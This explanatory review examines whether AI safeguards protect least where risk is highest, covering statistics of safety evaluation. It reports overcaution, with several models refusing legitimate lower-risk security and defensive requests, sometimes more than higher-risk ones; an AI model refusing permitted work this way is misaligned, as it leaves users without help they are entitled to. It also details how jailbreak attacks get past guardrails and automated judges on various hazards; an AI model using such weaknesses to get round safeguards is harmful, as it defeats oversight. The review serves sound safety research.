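Kang and colleagues tested five of the most advanced guardrails against attacks, using only unsafe examples that all five had caught without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of those examples that a guardrail passed as safe once an attack was added. The average rate ranged from 19.8% for WildGuard to 92.8% for Granite Guardian 5B.

| Guardrail | Average | Finance | Social media (mean of three sets) | Education |
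|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 3.6% | 17.4% | 26.8% |
| LLM Guard | 64.5% | 33.2% | 51.0% | 85.4% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% | 42.0% | 74.8% | 89.2% |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% | 58.8% | 75.8% | 87.1% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% | 84.2% | 99.2% | 99.7% |

Without attacks, Granite Guardian 5B had the best F1 score of all 19 guardrails on human resources, but the attacks got past it there 99.3% of the time.

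The most direct support for the view comes from the EU AI Act examples. Eight of their categories correspond to practices that the Act prohibits, such as subliminal manipulation. The others, such as bias in insurance, are less strictly regulated. Attacks succeeded much less often on the prohibited practices, and WildGuard let almost none of those attacks through. Kang and colleagues suggest that the prohibited practices may be easier to recognise as harmful, and that developers may have done less to harden their guardrails on the others.

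How strongly this bears on severity depends partly on why legislators ban a practice. They may ban it because it does great damage, but also because it violates a right or because no safeguard would make it acceptable. Manipulating the price of a major currency could hurt more people than one deceptive advertisement. The Act's bans also apply to ways of using AI and do not cover questions about making biological weapons, which would be near the top of most lists of grave harms.

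The comparison also comes from a single domain, and the evidence from other domains is mixed. All five guardrails resisted attacks better in finance, where the rules cover fraud and money laundering, than in education, where many rules concern cheating and fairness. But all five also did better in finance than on social media, where the rules cover terrorism and child sexual exploitation alongside much milder matters. Averages for a whole domain combine too many kinds of harm to settle the question. Guardrails are also only part of the protection. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, has since compared hazards by testing language models themselves under attack.

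The guardrails may have performed better on the prohibited practices because the examples of those violations were more obvious. The instructions for writing the examples asked for violations that were "clear and actionable", though some were to be subtler than others. A model will probably write a more obvious violation from a firmly worded ban than from a vaguer rule.

The choice of examples matters as well. Leaving aside the rare case where an attack draws attention to something a guardrail had missed, the protection that remains under attack is

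share caught under attack = share caught without an attack × share of those still caught under attack.

The attack test measures only how often guardrails still catch examples they caught before the attack. Suppose a guardrail normally catches 40% of grave examples and still catches 95% of those under attack, while it normally catches 80% of minor examples and still catches 70% of those. It looks far more robust on grave examples, but under attack it catches only 38% of them, against 56% of minor ones. These figures are invented, but the test did exclude a large share of examples. Of the five guardrails, LLM Guard caught the fewest violations of the EU AI Act, 58.4%, so at least four in ten examples probably never entered the test. Those would have included any grave requests that the guardrails were worst at detecting.

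### When a grave request looks like ordinary work

Severity is separate from clarity, meaning how plainly a request shows that answering it would be harmful. A request for help poisoning a reservoir is high in both. A question about how a virus binds to human cells may have the same severity but little clarity, because a vaccine researcher would ask it too. A request for a racist joke is clear, but answering it could do far less damage.

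The main objection is that the arguments from clear rules and scarce legitimate requests depend on how clear a request is, and some of the gravest requests are unclear. Many are dual-use, meaning that the same answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), writing from OpenAI in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that most high-risk biology queries are dual-use. As an example of how refusal training handles unclear purposes, they describe how OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused a more suspicious-looking one that asked for exactly the same information.

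Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that across categories of harm, guardrails' verdicts varied with how explicit a request was, even when its intent stayed the same.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether safeguards in biology respond more to how severe a hazard is or to how clear it is. They wrote 61 tasks based on published research, many with alarming vocabulary, and 46 fictional tasks that resembled normal laboratory work but contained a hazard that only careful analysis would reveal. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it carry out tasks on both kinds. If safeguards responded to severity, the models should have refused the fictional tasks more often.

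Nearly all of the 16 combinations refused the published research more often than the concealed hazards. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the research and from 1% to 62% on the hazards. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91, so a system that caught more hazards generally did so by refusing more of everything. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model had begun to reason about the task. Wintermute and colleagues think the wording of the requests triggered refusals of both the research and the hazards. They do not claim that every research task was safe to answer, so some of those refusals may reflect a deliberately strict policy, but that would not explain why the hazards got through more often.

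Computer security has the same problem, since the people who repair a flaw and the people who exploit it both need to understand it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) contains 430 tasks built around vulnerable software. In each task, a model had to find and explain a flaw, demonstrate that it was real, and then turn it into a working attack. The demonstration is the ambiguous step, because programmers use demonstrations to test repairs, but some are nearly attacks already. Three security experts rated each demonstration by how much more work someone would need to do to misuse it, and put 157 at lower risk and 273 at higher risk.

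None of the ten models tested separated lower-risk from higher-risk requests well. Five of the seven closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, refused every request. GPT-5.6 Terra, which showed the largest difference in the right direction, refused 3.8% of the lower-risk requests and 12.8% of the higher-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk requests (93.0%) than of the higher-risk ones (75.8%). The three models with downloadable parameters hardly refused anything.

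People also find the line hard to draw. In Saebo and colleagues' study, pairs of experts put a request on the same side of it 82.4% of the time. But a safeguard that refuses more often when the danger is lower has a bigger problem than disagreement over borderline cases.

### Whether strictness can replace clarity

The best reply is that a safeguard does not need to know what someone intends if the possible harm is bad enough. Let *p* be the probability that answering a request would lead to harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *B* the benefit to a legitimate user. Refusing does more good than answering when

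*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm would be nine times the benefit, a developer should refuse a request once the chance of harm passes 10%. If the harm would be 9,999 times the benefit, the threshold drops to 0.01%. The graver the harm, the less clearly harmful a request has to be to justify refusal, so a developer can reasonably refuse a whole subject without working out who is asking. Some developers have built classifiers solely for weapons-related requests.

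The five strict models in CyberDualEval show that safeguards can hold where the risk is higher, at least when nobody is attacking them. These models refused all 703 requests that Saebo and colleagues counted as risky, which were 273 higher-risk demonstrations and 430 requests for a working attack. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests, including every lower-risk demonstration. Legitimate requests are common in computer security because defenders need much of what attackers need, so the argument that strict safeguards would block few of them fails there. After agents from OpenAI broke into its systems in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face found that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, and it switched to models it could run itself.

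Wrongful refusals seem less common in biology, but they still happen. Marshall and colleagues also asked 144 harmless biology questions, and most models answered more than 98% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most dangerous prompts, answered only 76.3%. Most of the questions it wrongly refused were close to dangerous subjects, so the refusals would affect people who study viruses more than students of cell biology.

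Developers can also try to limit what an answer contains instead of deciding whether to refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging security requests by their technical content, since a malicious user can lie about the purpose. OpenAI applied a similar idea to the model's own answers when it trained GPT-5. Each answer to a safety-related prompt earned a reward

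*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is how helpful it is and *s* is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation makes *s* zero, so the answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A minor one might leave *s* at 0.8, and a very helpful answer (*h* = 0.9) would then earn 0.72, more than a perfectly safe but less helpful answer with *h* = 0.6. Training of this kind tolerates small violations and puts its full weight on preventing severe ones, as this view would predict.

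Yuan and colleagues compared o3, trained to refuse, with GPT-5 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, which they sorted by the user's apparent intent. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. They also tested both models on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. Among unsafe answers, the share rated moderately or highly harmful was 42.7% for o3 and 14.7% for GPT-5.

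The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so OpenAI also trained two smaller models that differed only in that. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer overall. On the biology prompts, it made unsafe answers less severe but no less frequent. These results are encouraging for the view, but they come from OpenAI's own evaluation, which relies largely on automated judges.

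Strictness can make up for doubt about a user's purpose, but neither approach helps if the safeguard fails to detect that the subject is dangerous. In BioTIER, most models answered every prompt on one theme in the gravest tier, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety. The four most cautious models refused at least 94% of the dangerous prompts overall but answered up to 83% of those on this theme, which accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts they wrongly answered. Wintermute and colleagues' concealed hazards pose a similar problem, because a strict rule about toxins cannot stop a request that the filter does not recognise as being about a toxin.

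It also protects only the systems whose developers choose to use it. Among the models with downloadable parameters in BioTIER, the highest refusal rate on the dangerous prompts was 47.1%, and the model that refused least answered 379 of the 398. Someone refused by a well-protected model can ask one of these models the same question.

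## The view that the answer depends on how risk and effect are measured

People who hold the first two views assume that inputs can be ranked in a single order, from least to most protected. According to the third view, there are several possible rankings, so nobody can say where protection is weakest without first saying how to measure it. The same test results can make either of two groups of inputs look less protected, depending on how one compares them, and some apparent differences between groups come from the choice of prompts, small samples or mistakes by the judge. People who hold this view do not claim that safeguards work equally well everywhere.

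### The same results on different scales

Suppose a safeguard lowers the unsafe-response rate from 10% to 1% on prompts in group A and from 80% to 40% on prompts in group B. Suppose also that an unsafe response does ten units of harm in group A and one unit in group B.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-response rate without the safeguard | 10% | 80% | |
| Unsafe-response rate with it | 1% | 40% | |
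| Fall in percentage points | 9 | 40 | B |
| Share of unsafe responses removed | 90% | 50% | A |
| Odds ratio (lower means a stronger effect) | 0.09 | 0.17 | A |
| Growth in safe responses | 1.1 times | 3 times | B |
| Harm prevented per 100 prompts | 90 units | 40 units | A |

The odds of an unsafe response are the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of safe ones. The odds ratio is the odds with the safeguard divided by the odds without it, which is (1/99) ÷ (10/90) for A and (40/60) ÷ (80/20) for B.

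Group B has the higher baseline risk. Safeguards protect least where risk is highest if their effect is measured by the share of unsafe responses removed, but not if it is measured by the percentage-point fall in the unsafe response rate.

Even the choice between counting unsafe responses and counting safe ones can reverse a ranking. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (Shannin and Brumback, 2021) describes the same problem in medicine, where a comparison can depend on whether researchers count deaths or recoveries. The same reversal appears in Qi and colleagues' comparison of the original and chat versions of two models. Harmful answers fell by a slightly larger proportion in Llama 2's chat version than in Gemma's, but safe answers tripled for Llama 2 and rose almost sevenfold for Gemma.

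Some disagreement between measures is unavoidable when two groups start from different rates. A safeguard that cuts the rate of unsafe responses from 10% to 5% in one group and from 80% to 40% in another has the same relative effect on both, but prevents eight times as many unsafe responses in the second. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) quotes the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's more general point that a real effect will usually be uniform across groups on at most one measure. The effect of almost any safeguard therefore varies with baseline risk on some measure.

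Statisticians have looked for a scale on which effects vary least, because researchers could then apply a result from one group to another more safely. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) argued mathematically that percentage points vary more than the two ratios do. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) replied that this result depends on the coordinates used to describe the possible outcomes, and that other coordinates can favour a different scale. If that is right, mathematics alone does not supply a neutral scale, and the choice has to depend on the decision to be made.

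### Matching the scale to the decision

Percentage points suit a developer who wants to prevent as many unsafe responses as possible and considers them equally harmful. If the developer can run the safeguard on a million requests from only one group, the safeguard would prevent 90,000 unsafe responses in A or 400,000 in B.

The relative reduction is more useful for judging whether a safeguard slows down a persistent attacker. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success is 1 divided by the failure rate. The safeguard raises that number from 10 to 100 in group A, but only from 1.25 to 2.5 in group B. The relative reduction is also useful for studying whether a safeguard detects one kind of request less reliably than another.

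Odds ratios are convenient in statistical models because a model that adds effects on the log-odds scale can never predict a probability below 0% or above 100%. Zhang and colleagues used this scale in their formula for separating the difficulty of a prompt from the difficulty of a language. But odds ratios are a poor choice for practical decisions, because few people can picture what a ratio of 0.17 would mean for users.

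When the groups' harms differ in severity, the relevant quantity is harm prevented. Estimating it requires judging how much worse one harm is than another, but a rough judgement is often enough. In the example, A comes first whenever its harm is more than 40/9, or about 4.4, times as severe as B's. Two experts who put that ratio at 10 and 1,000 would therefore both choose A.

A safeguard's effect also differs from the risk that remains after it. With the safeguard in place, 100 prompts in group A still cause 10 units of harm, and 100 prompts in group B cause 40. The safeguard did more good in A, but a second safeguard would have more harm left to prevent in B. Someone deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs to know the remaining harm more than any measure of the safeguard's effect.

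### Groups with little room to improve

If a model would answer every prompt of some kind safely without the safeguard, the conditional effect on those prompts is zero, even if the safeguard would have stopped a harder version of the same request. Statisticians call this a floor effect. In the example, group A could gain at most 10 points and group B up to 80, so a comparison in percentage points favours B even before the test is run.

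When test prompts on grave subjects are blunt, a model may refuse all of them with or without a particular guardrail. The guardrail will then look useless on the subjects its developer built it for. Harder prompts can reveal an effect, but testers often find them by keeping prompts that a model has already failed on, which creates another problem.

### Prompts chosen because they failed once

Prompts that failed once will, on average, fail less often the next time, even if nothing about the system has changed. This is because some of them failed partly by bad luck, which does not repeat. This effect, called regression to the mean, can be mistaken for a safeguard that works or for one that backfires.

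Suppose a collection contains 100 prompts that draw an unsafe response 80% of the time and 900 that do so 5% of the time. On the first run, about 125 prompts fail, 80 from the first group and 45 from the second. A tester labels these 125 "high-risk", adds a safeguard that has no effect, and runs the whole collection again. Only about 66 of the 125 fail this time, so their failure rate appears to fall from 100% to 53%. About 59 of the 875 prompts that passed the first time now fail, so their failure rate appears to rise from zero to 7%. The total is still about 125, but the safeguard seems to have protected the riskiest prompts and made the others more dangerous.

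Real prompts vary enough for this to matter. Larsen found that a model's decisions changed more between runs on the prompts it was more likely to answer. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed. By that definition, 89.3% of copyright requests and 22% of hacking requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. The categories came from a rough keyword search, but a tester who selected prompts after one failure could still see a large false improvement on copyright and almost none on self-harm, then mistake the difference for a property of the safeguard.

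*Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared two pairs of language models question by question on tests of knowledge. As regression to the mean predicts, accuracy mostly rose on questions where it had started low and mostly fell where it had started high. But regression did not explain all of the changes. Llama 3.1 became less accurate in physics and more accurate in law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite, and chance alone would not produce these differences between subjects.

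Researchers can avoid this by choosing prompts using one set of runs and measuring the effect on fresh runs, with and without the safeguard. Even then, the results apply only to hard prompts. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar in 30 languages, favoured sentences that several models had got wrong and kept a second set that at most one had got wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.36 on the hard sentences and 0.94 on the others, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The hard sentences may well be harder for everyone, but neither score alone would measure how well the model handles ordinary text.

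### Comparing the effects in two groups

Statistical significance depends on sample size as well as effect size. A common mistake is to test a safeguard separately on two groups, find a significant effect in only one, and conclude that the safeguard works better in that group.

Suppose testers send 1,000 ordinary prompts and 50 grave ones to a system with and without a safeguard. The safeguard lowers the unsafe-response rate from 30% to 20% in both groups. If the two versions' answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 6 to 14 points on ordinary prompts and from about −7 to 27 points on grave ones. Only the first interval excludes zero, although the estimated effects are identical. Many grave categories have few prompts, so treating an interval that includes zero as evidence of no effect will tend to make safeguards look ineffective where the harm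 is worst.

The correct test looks at the difference between the two effects. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two effects. Here the difference is zero, with an interval of about 17 points either way. The safeguard could be much better or much worse on grave prompts, and the test is too small to tell which.

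Comparing a safeguard's effect between groups takes far more data than estimating its average effect. When testers split a sample into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups' effects is about twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes roughly four times as many prompts, so a benchmark just large enough to show that a safeguard works is too small to show which group it works better for.

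### What zero failures can show

Small groups also make perfect scores hard to interpret. Suppose a safeguard fails on a proportion *p* of prompts. The chance that *n* independent prompts produce no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

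By the rule of three, if no failures occur in n trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 24 trials, that bound is about 12.5% (the exact figure is 11.7%). For 3,000 trials, it is 0.1%, which would still allow 1,000 unsafe responses in every million requests of that kind. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

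The trials also have to be independent and resemble the requests the tester cares about. Running 24 prompts 125 times each produces 3,000 answers but only weak evidence about a 25th prompt. The bound also does not apply to attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the safeguard, because those prompts are not a random sample.

Developers' reports count trials in incompatible ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several companies. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's counted a challenge as a success if any of between 5 and 30 attempts worked. A reported 0% cannot be interpreted without the number of trials, because it could come from ten trials or ten thousand, or from rounding down a small number of failures.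 The paper picked one result per developer, so it does not measure how common the practice is.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states the limit more formally. For any scoring rule and any maximum number of trials, there is a failure rate below which a clean result is no longer informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers can help by making failures common enough to observe. But it measures a milder kind of failure, and a low rate of borderline answers is not the same as a low rate of catastrophic ones.

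### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have tried to get around the need for millions of trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, a method that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers first alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They collect answers from this altered model and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it:

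estimated rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*(*y*) × *P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*).

Here *h*(*y*) is 1 if the answer *y* is harmful and 0 if it is safe, and *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models write *y*. A harmful answer that the altered model is 100 times more likely to write than the original counts as one-hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method could estimate failure rates of around 0.01%. An ordinary test with no failures in 500 samples could only rule out rates above about 0.6%, sixty times higher.

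The method estimates the failure rate for one prompt at a time, and it needs access to the model's internals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead forecast how likely the worst prompt is to produce a given behaviour once a model has received far more prompts than anyone tested. They estimated this probability for each prompt in their tests and found that the highest value rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. In an invented example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance, a forecaster can extend the trend to larger numbers of prompts, though the real trend need not be so regular. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

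Both methods get more information from small samples, but they cannot correct for testing the wrong prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates varied substantially with the reference set of prompts. A forecast based on ordinary users will be too low for people trying to cause the failure.

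### Many subgroups at once

A benchmark with many categories will produce some striking differences by chance. Li and colleagues' test covered 84 kinds of risk. If a safeguard worked equally well on all 84, testers who compared each one with the overall average at the usual 5% threshold would still expect about four false differences. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁸⁴, or almost 99%.

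Testers can adjust for the number of comparisons, for example with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.) *PresenceBench* (2026) tests how chatbots adapt to a user's state of mind. In it, a system designed to adapt its replies failed a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases, while the plain version failed in 1 of 72. The p-value was 0.116 before adjustment and 0.579 after it, and *PresenceBench* reasonably treats the result as a lead to follow up. But the result does not show that the system is safe, because the confidence interval runs from a slight improvement to an increase of almost 16 percentage points in the failure rate.

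Adjustment has a cost, because it makes real differences harder to detect, especially in small groups. Partial pooling offers a different solution. Instead of asking whether each group's result is significant, it moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves the least certain estimates furthest:

pooled estimate = *w* × group's own estimate + (1 − *w*) × overall average, with *w* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²).

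In this formula, *t* measures how much the true effects differ between groups, and *s* is the standard error of this group's estimate. Suppose the average effect is 10 points, *t* is 5, and one small group shows an effect of 30 points with a standard error of 10. Its weight *w* is 0.2, so its pooled estimate is 14 points. If a much larger group showed the same 30-point effect with a standard error of 2, its pooled estimate would be about 27 points.

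*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of health data, uses pooling because separate estimates tend to exaggerate the differences between groups. Pooling also helps when researchers single out a group because its result looked impressive. In simulations, *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) found that unpooled intervals for groups chosen this way missed the true effect too often when the real differences between groups were small. A pooled model that estimated the size of those differences from the data performed well whether the differences were small or large.

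Pooling can hide a real exception. If a safeguard works well on 83 subjects and fails on the 84th, which has only ten prompts, the formula will pull the bad result towards the good average. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which too much pooling biases an estimate and too little leaves it unstable. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) illustrates the trade-off in education by comparing a new and an older method of borrowing information for small groups of students. For one group of about 25, the new method's 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time, against 69% for the older method, but its typical error was nearly twice as large.

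Medical researchers face the same problem when they study only high-risk patients. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Group Average Treatment Effects in High-Risk Populations with Unobserved Target Membership*, reduced the uncertainty by learning from all patients and giving more weight to those likely to be at high risk. This assumes that, among similar patients with the same risk score, those truly at high risk respond to treatment like the rest. In simulations that badly broke this assumption, the bias grew. The same method for AI safeguards would assume that a safeguard has the same effect on a dangerous request as on a similar harmless one with the same estimated risk. A well-disguised attack clearly breaks that assumption, so a pooled figure for grave requests should appear alongside the raw one.

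### Changing the judge or the random seed

A larger sample reduces random error, but not the error from a judge that makes the same mistakes throughout. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six widely used automated judges on the same two sets of responses, which people had already labelled. The first set had 400 responses to attacks, including refusals. The second had 330 and no refusals, so it contained more ambiguous cases. Five judges relied on a general language model, and Mu gave them all the same one so that only the judging methods differed.

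The best judge, JADES, agreed with people 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. It breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people 85.5% of the time on the second set, but people confirmed only 64.7% of the attacks it marked as successful. Mu's figures imply that it wrongly marked about 30 responses as successful and missed about 18 real successes. Because those errors partly cancelled out, it would have reported a success rate of about 26%, compared with the human figure of 22%. An average can therefore be nearly right even when one verdict in seven is wrong, and the errors may not cancel within each category. The test is limited because both sets are in English and each came from a team that had also built one of the six judges.

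*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found judges to be less accurate. On over 6,000 human-labelled responses to attacks, four judges did only slightly better than chance on average. HarmBench's judge, which agreed with people 88.3% of the time on Mu's first set, was right as little as 45% of the time on one model's responses. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals, so its results don't show how accurate judges are in general.

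Its more important finding for subgroup evaluation is that judge accuracy varied with the category of harm, the model and the attack. Suppose the true unsafe-response rate is 10% in two categories and a judge flags every unsafe response. If it also flags 2% of safe responses in the first category and 12% in the second, the measured rates will be about 12% and 21%. Testers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates for each category, but a single overall accuracy figure is not enough.

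Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by fixed rules, but 64% and 36% when judged by ChatGPT. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models and found an even larger swing. The attack that ranked first under one judge, with a 96.0% success rate, ranked last under another, with 2.7%. The judge that produced the 96.0% rate counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it did not answer the request.

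The number of attempts mattered too. One attack led another by 32 points, then trailed it by 50 points after Nguyen and colleagues changed how many responses each could produce and how one of them organised its search. They used only 50 requests and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant, but gaps this large are unlikely to be noise.

Training adds another source of variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how further training on ordinary questions and answers can make a model less likely to refuse unsafe requests. They produced 150 checkpoints, or saved versions, from two small open models and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random elements of training. In the most extreme case, a model trained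 on the same data with the same settings fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. That nine-point gap is as large as group A's improvement in the earlier example, but it compares the best and worst of five runs, and two typical runs would differ less.

The benchmark's 440 requests cover 44 categories with ten requests each, so a single changed answer moves a category's score by ten points. A category with no failures could have a true failure rate as high as 26%. The benchmark can show that a model's overall behaviour has shifted, but it is far too small to rank the categories from one run.

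### Patterns that hold on every scale

The choice of scale, sample and judge can change the answer, but some patterns are the same on every sensible scale. The simplest is the direction of an effect. If a safeguard lowers the unsafe-response rate for one group and raises it for another, percentage points, relative risks and odds ratios all show the same group benefiting. The scales also give the same answer about which group benefited more whenever both groups start from the same rate.

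Shannin and Brumback proved a result that helps compare groups with different starting rates. If the relative change in unsafe responses and the relative change in safe ones both favour the same group, so do the percentage-point difference and the odds ratio. Suppose a safeguard cuts the rate of unsafe responses from 50% to 10% on ordinary requests and from 60% to 40% on riskier ones. Unsafe responses fall by 80% on ordinary requests and 33% on riskier ones, while safe responses rise by 80% and 50%. The safeguard therefore helps ordinary requests more on all four scales.

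They also calculated that the scales disagree one time in six when all four rates are random numbers between 0% and 100%. The scales cannot disagree when a safeguard helps one group and harms the other, which happens in half of those random cases, so they disagree in one in three of the cases where both effects have the same direction. Real safety results are not random numbers, so the rate in practice could be higher or lower, but the scales agree often enough that it is worth checking whether they do.

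Comparisons of the risk that remains do not have this problem, because they involve one rate per group. In Saebo and colleagues' test of security requests, Claude Opus 4.8 refused a larger share of the lower-risk requests than of the higher-risk ones. A different sample or definition of risk might change that result, but a different scale cannot. Likewise, further training on the two ordinary datasets made both of the open models that Fraser and colleagues tested more harmful with every seed, so the direction of the change was reliable even though its size was not.

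The third view is therefore right that the claim "safeguards work least where risk is highest" is incomplete, but that doesn't mean the question has no answer. Much of the disagreement over scale disappears once someone says what decision the result is for. The problems with samples and judges are more serious because they remain even after the decision is specified.

### What a subgroup evaluation should report

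A reader can check most of these problems if an evaluation gives the following information for each group:

- The number of prompts and the number of unsafe responses, with and without the safeguard. Anyone can then work out the effect on any scale. Medical papers often leave such figures out. Shannin and Brumback cite a review of 222 papers in which 35% did not report the underlying risks anywhere.
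- How the testers chose the prompts, and whether they measured the effect on fresh runs. Twenty runs of one prompt should not count as twenty prompts.
- The number of attempts per prompt, the model's settings and the variation between runs. If training is part of the comparison, this includes the variation between seeds. Fraser and colleagues suggest that five runs of one model may be more informative than single runs of five models.
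- The judge's false alarms and misses in that group, checked against human labels.
- A confidence interval for the difference between groups, and an upper bound wherever the number of failures is zero.
- Every subgroup the testers examined, including the ones that showed nothing, and which comparisons they had planned in advance. If they pooled the estimates, the raw figures should appear as well.
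- Any severity weights, with the value at which the ranking would change.

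## Whether grave requests stay better protected under attack

A grave subject is well protected only if models refuse harmful requests about it even when the requests are reworded. Kang and colleagues found that guardrails resisted attacks better on practices the EU AI Act prohibits than on less regulated ones. MLCommons provides the most direct comparison between hazards for language models themselves.

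### The MLCommons test

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with downloadable parameters on 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. The models received the prompts both as written and with known attacks applied. The results cover 11 attacks because a problem with the judge ruled out a twelfth. Each test consisted of one message and one reply, so the attacker could not learn from a refusal.

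An automated judge scored each reply on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gave practical help. For most hazards, a reply counted as unsafe if it got the top score on either scale, so a reply that condemned a crime could still count as unsafe if it explained how to commit it.

The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain prompts − safe-response rate on the same prompts under attack.

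A gap of 10 points means that attacks raised the unsafe-response rate by 10 percentage points. The counts in the second column below are calculated from the published percentages, based on 192 replies per hazard (24 prompts sent to each of eight models).

| Hazard | Unsafe replies to plain prompts (of 192) | Unsafe rate, plain | Unsafe rate, under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
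| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 22 | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
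| Hate | 34 | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All hazards | 234 (of 2,112) | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The highest rate of unsafe responses for any hazard was 13 times the lowest on plain prompts, but only 1.5 times the lowest under attack. Violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, which had the lowest rates on plain prompts, had the largest increases under attack. Sexual content, which had the highest rate on plain prompts, became slightly safer. Maple and colleagues suggest that models recognise grave requests when they are stated plainly but not when an attack disguises them. Attacks can therefore undo more refusals for the hazards that models refuse most.

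Grave requests kept some of their advantage under attack. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes the safety benchmark behind these hazard categories, distinguishes physical hazards, which could directly cause physical harm, from nonphysical ones, which could cause psychological, social or economic damage. Violent crimes, weapons, child sexual exploitation, sex-related crimes and suicide fit the first description, and their average unsafe-response rate rose from 6.4% to 16.4%. The average for non-violent crimes, defamation, intellectual property, hate and privacy rose from 14.0% to 21.0%. The gap shrank from 7.6 points to 4.6, but every physical hazard still had a lower rate under attack than every nonphysical one.

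Part of that remaining difference may come from the scoring rules. A hateful speech or a defamatory article is harmful in itself, so a model can break the rule just by writing one. For weapons, a reply counts as unsafe only if it treats the request as acceptable or gives practical help.

### Small counts and low starting rates

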